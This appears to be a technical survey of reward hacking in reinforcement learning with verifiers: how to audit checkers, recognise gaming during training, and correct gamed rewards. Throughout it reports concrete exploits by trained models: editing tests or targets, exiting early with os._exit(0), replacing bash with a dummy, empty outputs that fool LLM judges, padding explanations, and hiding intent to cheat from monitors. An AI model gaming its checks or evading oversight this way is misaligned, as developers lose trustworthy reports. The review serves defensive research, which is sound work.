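Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, or 17%. All ten were of one type, in which the right number appeared in the text without a proper final answer, and math-verify accepted every output of that type. A policy can learn to produce only that type, so a breakdown by type is more informative than the average. Another checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. An SMT verifier that times out on every input would also accept no wrong outputs.

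Two simple optimisers then tried to raise the reward. One kept the output templates that scored best and mutated them. The other was a small reinforcement learner with one adjustable number per template. Ray scored the final outputs with the strict verifier:

| Optimiser and task | Final reward from the buggy verifier | Share correct | Share correct with the strict verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
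| Template search, arithmetic | 0.967 | 15.4% | 76.2% |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.000 | 15.0% | 79.2% |
| Small learner, arithmetic | 0.972 | 16.9% | 90.6% |
| Small learner, tool calls | 1.000 | 17.8% | 91.6% |

A separate search found an exploit within two queries to the buggy verifier in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries it found one in every trial. This speed reflects the templates more than the search. If each query drew a template at random, a 94% success rate after two queries implies that about three quarters of the arithmetic templates were exploits. Ray trained no language model, and a policy writing Dafny can produce far more kinds of programs, both correct and incorrect. But the optimisers found exploits using only the reward, without seeing the verifier's code, and that result does carry over.

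### An audit that predicted how training would go wrong

Ray's study doesn't show whether an audit can predict the result of training a language model. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*.

The task was to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool, and there were only 124,416 possible combinations. A program could therefore try every combination and list the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision. These are sets of features that fix the decision whatever values the others take, and that stop doing so if any feature is removed. This gave an exact oracle:

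```
precision    =  cited features that belong to some minimal reason / all cited features
recall       =  share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites
true reward  =  2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),  minus penalties
```

The reward penalizes explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features that include a complete reason, but only three of the eight matter, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true reward is 0.55.

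Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of faulty verifier and measured each one's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, with a tie counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The test explanations included faithful ones, incomplete ones, ones with the wrong decision, and padded ones that cited every feature.

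They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps on each reward. Its true score on 96 new cases started at 0.731. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two random seeds:

| Verifier | What it does | Selection error | Bias | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes the true reward | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.453 | Generous | 0.714 |
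| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features fix the decision | 0.209 | Generous | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | Generous | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | Strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | Has another model identify the cited features | 0.090 | Strict | 0.865 |
| Stale policy | Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | Strict | 0.875, 0.840 |
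| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | Generous | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency verifier gave the clearest case of gaming, scoring the final explanations at 0.940 when their true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. An explanation that cites every feature always contains a sufficient reason, so this verifier gave full marks to the eight-feature explanation whose true score was 0.55. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

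The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so whole groups received full reward and 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal. To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied the selection error by the share of steps with a signal, which a short pilot run can estimate:

```
loss of true score  ≈  1.81 × selection error × share of steps with a signal   (generous verifiers)
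loss of true score  ≈  0.77 × selection error × share of steps with a signal   (strict verifiers)
```

The loss is relative to training on the exact reward. For one sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the observed loss was 0.20, but the formula had been fitted to a set of runs that included this one.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training code for different software and hardware, and recorded predictions before each new set of runs. Nine predictions held, six failed, and one held only within the margin of error. They could not test their predictions about a larger model because the model did not fit in memory.

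The replication found the same kinds of damage. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the model again cited more features than when trained on the exact reward. Recall-only rewards also led to padding, outcome-only rewards again left most steps without a signal, and the stale-policy and coarse verifiers did little harm. Generous verifiers still did more damage than strict ones for the same selection error, although the estimated ratio of 3.2 could plausibly be from 1.0 to 10.5.

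The amount of damage did not replicate. In the first new set of runs, the formula's predictions were far too high:

| Verifier | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Coarse | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Stale policy | 0.051 | −0.004 |

It also ranked the wrong verifier as the worst. In all the replication runs, the sufficiency reward reduced performance by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tried training more of the model's parameters, storing its weights at lower precision and the trained parameters at higher precision, and training for longer. None of these explained the difference.

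One successful prediction concerned a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, which at first lost almost nothing under the sufficiency reward. After more supervised training improved its performance on the task, it lost 0.087 under the same reward. A weak starting policy may therefore be unable to exploit a fault that it could exploit later, and an audit based only on the starting policy's outputs would miss that fault.

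A test on 14 real access-control policies was inconclusive. The verifiers' biases were the same as before, but the task was so easy that most training steps had no signal, and no loss was distinguishable from zero.

### Selection error for a pass-or-fail reward

For a reward that only passes or fails programs, selection error adds nothing to J. Take one correct and one incorrect program, with a the rate of unsound acceptance and b the rate of spurious rejection. The verifier prefers the incorrect program if it makes both errors, and the two tie if it makes exactly one:

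```
selection error  =  a×b + ½ × [a×(1 − b) + (1 − a)×b]  =  (a + b) / 2  =  (1 − J) / 2
```

A verifier with a J of 0.84 has a selection error of 0.08. Selection error is more useful for graded rewards, such as partial credit for proof obligations, where it can show that a padded or evasive attempt scores higher than an honest one.

Like J, it depends on which outputs the designer tests. The audit of the sufficiency verifier worked because the test explanations included padded ones, and the model later learned to pad. An SMT audit with no programs that fail after the last unrolled iteration would give a two-copy verifier an excellent score.

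### Why a clean sample is not enough

Suppose the designer audits 300 randomly chosen acceptances and finds them all correct. If a fraction r of acceptances were wrong, the chance of this would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of acceptances are wrong. This holds only for the policy and tasks in the sample, and only if the acceptances are independent. Three hundred acceptances from ten tasks would give little evidence about other tasks.

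A rate below 1% may still be too high. Consider a fault that the starting policy reaches once in 10,000 outputs:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A random sample of 300 outputs misses the fault | 97% of the time |
| Sample size for a 95% chance of including it | About 30,000 outputs |
| Expected occurrences in 200,000 verifier calls | 20 |

Tan's Dafny run made about that many calls. Each of the 20 occurrences could earn reward and make the fault more common, so 20 is a starting estimate and the total could be higher.

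Sampling only from accepted outputs makes an audit more likely to find the fault. If one output in ten passes, the fault accounts for one acceptance in 1,000, and an audit of 300 acceptances misses it 74% of the time. Concentrating on tasks where few outputs pass also helps, because GRPO reinforces those passes most strongly. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this during training on coding problems. Checking the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps, but with checks on random passes, roughly half of the outputs late in training were still hacks.

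Statistical extrapolation is another way to estimate rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small evaluation set to predict how often a behaviour will appear at a much larger scale. The method relies on future queries resembling past ones. But reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever earns reward, so a forecast from the starting policy could be much too low. The paper mentions optimising for the rare behaviour during evaluation as an alternative.

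### Searching for faults

An audit therefore has to search for faults as well as sample. A language model can act as the attacker. The designer tells it the loop bound, integer width, time limit and unsupported features, and asks for a program that earns the reward but fails on a concrete input. Running the program on that input confirms the exploit. If an exploit works, a fuzzer can generate variations of it. When Ray's fuzzer did this for one round, every new case passed the buggy verifier and failed the strict one.

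The number of exploits an audit finds depends on the attacker's skill. Rajan gave two models the same prompt for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three attempts, an average of 57.8%, and on 35 different tasks overall. In one of Claude Sonnet 4's exploits, the patch checked which functions were calling it and skipped the fix inside the two test functions. If a search finds nothing, the report should name the attacker and give the number of attempts, because a trained policy may be more persistent.

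Search shows that a fault exists but not how often the policy will reach it, so it works best together with sampling from the starting policy. For each exploit, the designer can look for similar outputs in the sample, and repair the verifier even if there are none. The designer should add every confirmed exploit to a permanent test set and rerun the set after any change to the solver, the time limit or the scoring code.

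The search also has to continue during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training an AI system with reinforcement learning, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories during the run.

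## Recognising gaming during training: known cases and their signs

An audit before training can find many faults in the verifier, but the policy may discover others during training. Reward rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to exploit the verifier, so the reward curve alone isn't enough to detect exploitation. Published cases show what else changes when a policy starts gaming its reward, and how soon.

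### A checker that tests too little

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker that worked exactly as written. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels. The checker applies the rule and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, both of these answers pass:

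```
rule:      a train is eastbound if it has a red car
shortcut:  train0 is eastbound
```

The shortcut gets both labels right but explains nothing. Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and checking the same answer again. The rule still works, but the shortcut fails because no train is called train0 any more.

They ran finished models on 1,000 tasks and counted the answers that passed only before the renaming:

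| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 |

Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR is too simple. OLMo-3 32B also had RLVR training but took no shortcuts, and the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing OLMo-3 with OLMo-3.1 gives better evidence, because OLMo-3.1 had the same setup with more reinforcement learning.

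About 92% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, where legitimate attempts usually fail. More reasoning effort also produced more legitimate solutions. GPT-5 Mini legitimately solved 8% of the hardest tasks at low effort and 44% at high effort, so its total score rose through both real solutions and shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to test whether the checker itself causes models to learn the shortcut. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the check after renaming, and tracked both scores in each run. With the original check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In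 the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

Comparing the two scores at step 200 would have revealed nothing wrong. This timing comes from a single run and could differ in another.

GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car1_1", and so on through the cars. A search for plain lists would miss this, but renaming catches it. The closest equivalent for an SMT reward is to repeat the check at another integer width or loop bound. If programs are checked only at 8 bits, a policy could write one that stores the right answers for all 256 inputs in a table. The verifier would correctly prove that program correct at 8 bits and refute it at 16.

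### Judges that approve empty answers

Learned judges have accepted far cruder outputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The larger Qwen2.5-72B compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

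On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". This opener and twelve similar ones, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", made up 99% of all responses. The judge approved about 90% of these outputs.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, its average acceptance rate for ten empty responses to MATH problems fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, which supports this explanation.

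In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) saw policies learn to submit empty outputs. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems with a 30-billion-parameter judge, using ten random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs, and five runs collapsed. Across all ten runs and ten more on grade-school problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

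Outputs averaged 34 words over the last 30 steps, compared with 85 words in ten runs with a judge that Li and colleagues had trained to resist such tricks. But two runs with that judge also ended below 30 words without collapsing, so short outputs don't prove gaming.

Another judge, general-verifier, is a model built for checking answers. In all five runs that used it, the policy collapsed into solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge generated the missing answer and approved it. This failure can't occur with an SMT solver alone, but it can occur if the reward sends programs the solver leaves undecided, such as those that time out, to a language model.

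### Tests that the policy can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave policies a puzzle they could cheat at. The task is to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. One Python file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second file holds the test. The policy returns both files, and its reward depends on running the test it returns. A hidden score checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

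Two of the eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to match an expression it could compute. It did this in about 60% of its outputs and never edited the test file.

Khalifa and colleagues also gave models supervised training on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated when trained with reinforcement learning alone, learned to overwrite the test so that it always returned true. Llama-3.1-8B had the same supervised training but almost never cheated.

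Someone monitoring only the test file would have missed everything Qwen2.5-3B did. Comparing both files with the originals catches both tricks. An SMT reward should compare the whole specification with a stored copy for the same reason.

The way outputs are sampled also affects the measured rate of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of outputs when it always took the most probable next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. A trick that is still rare could appear only in randomly sampled outputs, so both kinds of output are worth logging.

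The gaming carried over to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote the expected answers to visible tests into its code. The share of solutions passing those tests that did this rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after. A search for overwritten tests would have missed these solutions. The figures depend on another language model's judgments of which solutions cheated, and those judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

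Cheating can also fade and then return. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode and let them rewrite the function that runs the tests. The same sequence appeared with all five random seeds for each model:

| Training steps | What the policy mostly did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Rewrote the tests, but with checks that its own code failed | Low |
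| 10 to 25 | Tried to solve the problems | Low |
| 25 onward | Replaced the tests with print statements that cannot fail | High |

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, was rewriting the tests in 99.9% of outputs. When it had no access to the tests, it solved only 1.2% of problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access to them.

The policy had been attempting to cheat from the start, but a log of successful cheats would have shown little until about step 25. The drop in attempts after step 10 would also have seemed encouraging. Ma and colleagues saw audit failures fall to near zero in their Dafny runs. That decline is more reassuring because their reward penalized cheating throughout, but failed attempts are still worth counting until training ends.

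Whether a model returns to cheating seems to depend on how often it succeeds honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to rewriting tests, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B returned to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, cheating returned sooner. Tasks with few honest passes therefore need the closest monitoring.

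### Runs that end before anything can fail

A program returns an exit code when it ends, and by convention 0 means success. A test harness that checks only this code can't distinguish a completed test run from one that stopped early with code 0. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes the simplest exploit, in which the submitted solution calls `os._exit(0)` to end the process before any assertions run.

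*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* deliberately leaves a loophole of this kind in its training environments, following an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. It also lets the model cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to everything or by adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, found a more general exploit by itself. In one environment, the model learned to replace bash, the program that runs shell commands, with a dummy that always exits with code 0. The tests never ran, and the same trick worked on every problem. The designers had expected that evading the tests would take real reasoning about each problem, because there were many tests and the policy could neither overwrite them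 nor answer them with special cases.

An SMT reward based only on the verifier's exit code has the same weakness, particularly if the policy can run commands on the same machine. This exploit should be visible in the logs, because the checks would finish almost instantly and the verifier's list of proved obligations would be missing.

### Has a policy learned to cause timeouts?

There is no known case of a policy learning to earn reward by making an SMT solver time out. Gupta and Joshi mention none in their survey, which covers work published up to September 2026.

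This is weak evidence that it can't happen, because few policies could have earned more reward by doing it. Most of the rewards based on solver verdicts scored timeouts as failures, and the exception, by Zou and colleagues, showed no sign of gaming.

Three cases come closest, because in each of them a wrong output passed when the check did not do its job:

| Case | What went wrong | How it differs from an SMT timeout |
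|---|---|---|
| *Gaia2* | The agent's complicated code overwhelmed a language-model judge | The judge returned a wrong verdict instead of running out of time |
| GPT-OSS | A dummy program replaced bash, so no tests ran | The exploit needed access to the machine, and the tests didn't have to be hard |
| *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* | A bug stopped Lean from processing the proof | Reinforcement learning may not have taught the trick |

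*Gaia2* is the closest match because the agent gained reward by making its output harder to check. None of the three shows that a policy can learn to write formulas that are hard for a solver.

### Signs to log

Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation, so it should prompt a test before anyone changes the reward.

| Sign | If the policy is gaming | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
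|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts rise on certain tasks | Wrong programs stall the solver | Busy machines, or larger correct programs | Rerun old and new outputs on an idle machine with a longer limit, and run undecided programs on concrete inputs |
| Checks finish much faster | Programs are trivial, or the check didn't run | The policy has learned proofs that are quicker to check | Count the obligations proved and read the fastest outputs |
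| Outputs get shorter | A stock phrase or an empty file passes | The policy has dropped needless text | Score the shortest rewarded outputs with an oracle |
| Outputs for different tasks become alike | One trigger works everywhere | Correct programs share a template | Put the shared part into a program known to be wrong |
| Reward pulls away from the oracle score | The verifier accepts more wrong programs | The oracle can't settle the newer, harder programs | Score the same outputs both ways and examine the disagreements |

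**Timeouts.** The overall timeout rate can hide a serious change on a few tasks. Suppose 6% of outputs time out on each of 100 tasks, and the policy then learns to stall the solver on five of them, raising their timeout rate to 80%. The overall rate rises only to 9.7%, an increase that could easily be blamed on a busy machine.

A task-by-task log produces false alarms, however. With a 6% timeout rate and independent outputs, a group of eight outputs has a 1% chance of containing three or more timeouts. Tan's first run had 618 training tasks, so about six would reach three timeouts by chance on each pass through the set. A task deserves attention if it reaches three on several passes.

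It also helps to log the solver's resource count. If solving times rise but the count doesn't, busy machines are the likelier cause.

If the scoring rule gives zero for both timeouts and refutations, harder programs or slower machines are more likely explanations than gaming.

**Solving time.** Solving times need to be logged separately for proved, refuted and undecided outputs, because a change in the mix of verdicts can move the overall average. A cluster of proofs just under the time limit suggests that the reward depends partly on luck, and that other correct programs are probably timing out because they need slightly longer.

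Very fast proofs may come from a weak specification, as with the cowbell program, or from the drift towards coding styles that are quicker to verify. The number of proof obligations shows whether the verifier actually checked the program, but somebody has to read the program to find a weak specification.

**Length and similarity.** Monitoring length would have revealed the collapses that Zhao et al. and Li et al. describe, but not the padded explanations in the access-control study.

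Similar outputs across different tasks are more suspicious than similar outputs for the same task, which mean little because training normally makes a policy settle on one solution. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' run, the policy answered nearly every question with the same two words. Tan's short, repeated programs are a milder example.

Designers can test code shared by many rewarded programs fairly directly by moving it into another program. Suppose the shared code is a multiplication routine whose result the programs barely use. The designer can add the routine to a program that the verifier refutes, leaving the bug in place. If the verdict changes to a timeout or a proof, the routine triggers the change. A genuine loop invariant would not hide the bug in this way. Testing several wrong programs is useful because solver instability can also turn a single refutation into a timeout.

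**A gap between the training reward and an oracle's score** is the most direct sign of gaming, provided both scores come from the same outputs. If the training reward comes from training tasks and the oracle score from held-out ones, ordinary overfitting also produces a gap.

A steady gap between training reward and actual correctness is less worrying than a growing one. Gupta and Joshi's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that tests that did little harm still inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may have an ordinary bug, so the failure doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the tests.

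The size of the sample limits what the oracle can reveal. Suppose it checks 200 accepted outputs at each of two checkpoints:

| Wrong outputs among those accepted | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 4% | 2 points | 1.7 points |
| From 2% to 8% | 6 points | 2.2 points |

An oracle on this budget would detect the larger change but not the smaller one, so it would miss gaming until the gaming had begun to spread. The checks also need to be frequent, because successful cheating took over from about step 25 in Wu and Tang's runs and within 100 steps in the worst of Khalifa and colleagues' models.

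A policy can learn to fool an oracle even if that oracle never supplies its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against a reasoning judge learned to write outputs that also deceived a separate, stronger judge meant to expose them. For verified code, running the program on concrete inputs is a better oracle than asking another model, since the program either violates the specification on an input or doesn't.

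### Tasks with no honest solution

Another way to detect gaming is to set tasks that no honest answer can pass. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes two such settings among its eight. The model gets a programming problem in which one test expects a wrong output, so a correct program fails. A model that passes every test has fitted its program to the faulty one. In the default version, the model can decline to submit anything.

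In four pairs of open models, compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the later model always gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The comparisons use finished models, and for one pair the extra training also included another method, so they can't show when the change happened or which rewards caused it.

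A designer can find out when gaming happens by running a small set of impossible tasks on every checkpoint. For Dafny, one could reuse the request for a perfect square strictly between 4 and 8. A "proved" verdict on such a task must come from an assumption, an altered specification, a program that never returns, or a fault in the verifier. With an optimistic loop bound, these tasks also catch programs that always loop past the bound, since the formula contains none of their runs. A growing share of timeouts on impossible tasks would strongly suggest that the policy is learning to stall, especially if the share doesn't grow on ordinary tasks.

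The results should never feed back into the reward. If they did, these tasks would reward only exploits, and training would reinforce them. The method also misses policies that exploit weak specifications, because doing so gains nothing when the specification is impossible. It misses programs that go wrong only on long runs too, because an impossible specification would make them fail on short runs as well.

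### Reading what the policy writes

Numbers can show that something has changed, but somebody usually has to read the outputs to find out what it is. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues say that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large reinforcement learning runs, and urge AI companies to put a lot of effort into monitoring training transcripts.

Language models can do some of this reading. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, comparing ten transcripts raised a detector's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.45 to 0.63. But for cheats that depend on what the code means, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. A wrong program that stalls a solver would probably belong in that harder group, since its text need not look like cheating.

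Wu and Tang instead examined the model's internal activations. They extracted a direction in these activations from pairs of sentences about taking or refusing shortcuts, none of them about coding. Outputs that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than other outputs in 97% of comparisons. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. The result covers a single, blatant exploit, so it may not extend to subtler ones.

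The policy's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat before the plan succeeds. In Ma and colleagues' work, for example, the policy considered rewording a forbidden assumption. Training can also remove this sign. Khalifa and colleagues describe an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which a model at first openly rewrote grading scripts, then learned under further training pressure to hide its intentions while still cheating at a high rate. Comparing the altered files with the originals would still have revealed the changes.

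## Correcting a reward that is being gamed

Once a test confirms that a policy is gaming its reward, the designer should stop the run, take some of the wrong programs that earned reward, and find out why each one was rewarded, because the repair depends on the cause.

| What the diagnosis shows | Repair |
|---|---|
| The program meets a specification that misses the point | Rewrite the specification or drop the task |
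| The program changes the specification or assumes its conclusion | Compare it with the stored original, extend the proof check, and score violations below zero |
| The program fails only past the loop bound or at another integer width | Raise the bound or check the other width, and reward only complete checks |
| Wrong programs earn reward by timing out | Score timeouts as zero, or send them to a proof checker |
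| The solver or the translation produces a false proof | Fix or replace it, and run a second solver on accepted programs |
| Correct programs fail at random | Retry them, or correct the gradient |
| Correct programs fail because of their style | Allow more time, or consult another checker after a rejection |
| Nobody can fix the fault yet | Audit accepted programs and penalize the exploits |

Fixing the task or the verifier should come first, because that removes the reward for the exploit. It can also take little work or money. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites in a set of Python problems removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Rajan's automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

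A new search for exploits is needed after every repair. When Li and colleagues retrained a judge to resist the tricks they had found, the average number of wrongly accepted outputs per run fell from 655 to 42. A further search then found new tricks that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Why the training log isn't enough

A designer may know that some accepted programs are wrong without having found the fault. The proof by Moya and colleagues that the training log can't, in general, reveal them starts from a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and also some incorrect ones. Let p be the share of outputs that pass, which is also the average reward, and q the share of passing outputs that are wrong. Then for small changes:

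```
correct outputs            =  p × (1 − q)
change in correct outputs  =  (1 − q) × (change in p)  −  p × (change in q)
```

Reward rises while correctness falls when the share of passes that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the increase in the pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of passes rises from 20% to 40%, correct outputs fall from 40% to 36% of all outputs.

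Gradient training changes the ratio of exploits to correct outputs, even though both earn the same reward. In the smallest example that Moya and colleagues give, the policy chooses between one correct output, one exploit and one rejected output. The ratio rises if the exploit is already more common than the correct output, and falls if it is rarer.

In a language model, the outputs also share parameters. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, exploits and rejected outputs. The wrong share of passes grows exactly when:

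```
(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N)  +  q × |s_H − s_G|²  >  0
```

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so exploits can increase faster as they become more common.

Moya and colleagues ran simulations in which two thirds of outputs passed at the start. When 10% of those passes were wrong, reward and correctness both improved. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

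The log can't show whether the verifier has accepted wrong outputs. Suppose two runs have the same verifier, starting policy and random numbers, but every accepted output is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so the two logs are identical, including every probability and gradient, and an alarm computed from the log would go off in both runs or in neither.

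By the same argument, no correction based on the log alone is guaranteed to work. If the correct outputs and the exploits swapped labels, the log would stay the same, but any update that had reduced exploits would now reduce correct outputs. Penalizing drift from the starting policy doesn't solve this, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves without controlling the direction.

These results rule out guarantees, but a monitor may still work on a particular task if its designer knows something about correct programs. Watching solving times helps because it draws on such knowledge. Running programs on concrete inputs adds much stronger information, provided the specification is right.

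### Using audits to change the update

Moya and colleagues add that information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is really correct. The obvious next step is to push down the probability of the errors that the audits find. But this can also push down correct outputs, because the two kinds share parameters. Their correction therefore removes the part of the push that would change the overall pass rate:

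```
g        =  gradient of the pass rate
h        =  gradient of the probability of the audited errors
h_perp   =  h minus its component along g
update   =  g − λ × h_perp
```

The correction leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged at that moment, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct outputs. If the audits cover every error the policy makes, errors decline when

```
λ × |h_perp|²  >  h · g
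```

which means that the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards errors. Take a toy policy with two parameters, g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 1) and λ = 1. The rates of change are:

| Update | Passing outputs | Errors | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| With the correction | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Any λ above 0.5 would make errors decline here. If h pointed in the same direction as g, h_perp would be zero and no value of λ would help.

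Incomplete audits can still work if the errors they find are similar enough to the errors they miss that correcting the former also reduces the latter. A designer who audits accepted outputs at random can divide each discovered error's contribution to the correction by the probability that its output was audited. The resulting correction is right on average, but noisy if audits are rare.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers.

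After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the policy passed 99.4% of test prompts but solved only 2.2%. With every accepted output audited, it solved 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them was nearly as good, at 95.2%.

The recovery is impressive, but the exploit was simple, the researchers had planted it, and the audits were free of errors. The same correction would be harder to apply to verified code. If one output in ten passes in a run of 200,000 verifier calls, auditing a quarter of the acceptances takes 5,000 checks. At 684 seconds each, the average for Trivet's unbounded proofs of loop-free code, those checks would take about 40 days on one machine or 30 hours on 32. The time would rise with the pass rate.

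SMT verifiers also violate the assumption that every correct output passes. If the policy stops producing correct programs that the verifier rejects, it can produce fewer correct programs overall, even as the verifier accepts fewer incorrect ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

Some corrections need only the verifier's error rates instead of verdicts on individual outputs. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two of them. With a and b again the rates of unsound acceptance and spurious rejection, and r equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the backward correction undoes the average effect of the errors:

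```
corrected reward  =  (r − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

The forward correction reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, and needs only b. A weight of b for a pass and −(1 − b) for a failure has this effect. With a = 5% and b = 20%, the numbers are:

| Method | Pass | Failure | Average for a correct output | Average for an incorrect output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
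| Backward | +1.27 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

The backward correction restores the full difference of 1 between correct and incorrect outputs. The forward correction leaves the difference at 0.75, but correct outputs average exactly zero for any value of a.

Replacing the reward in GRPO with either set of numbers would have no effect, because GRPO's normalization cancels any shift or rescaling, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) explains. Designers therefore have to apply the correction after normalization.

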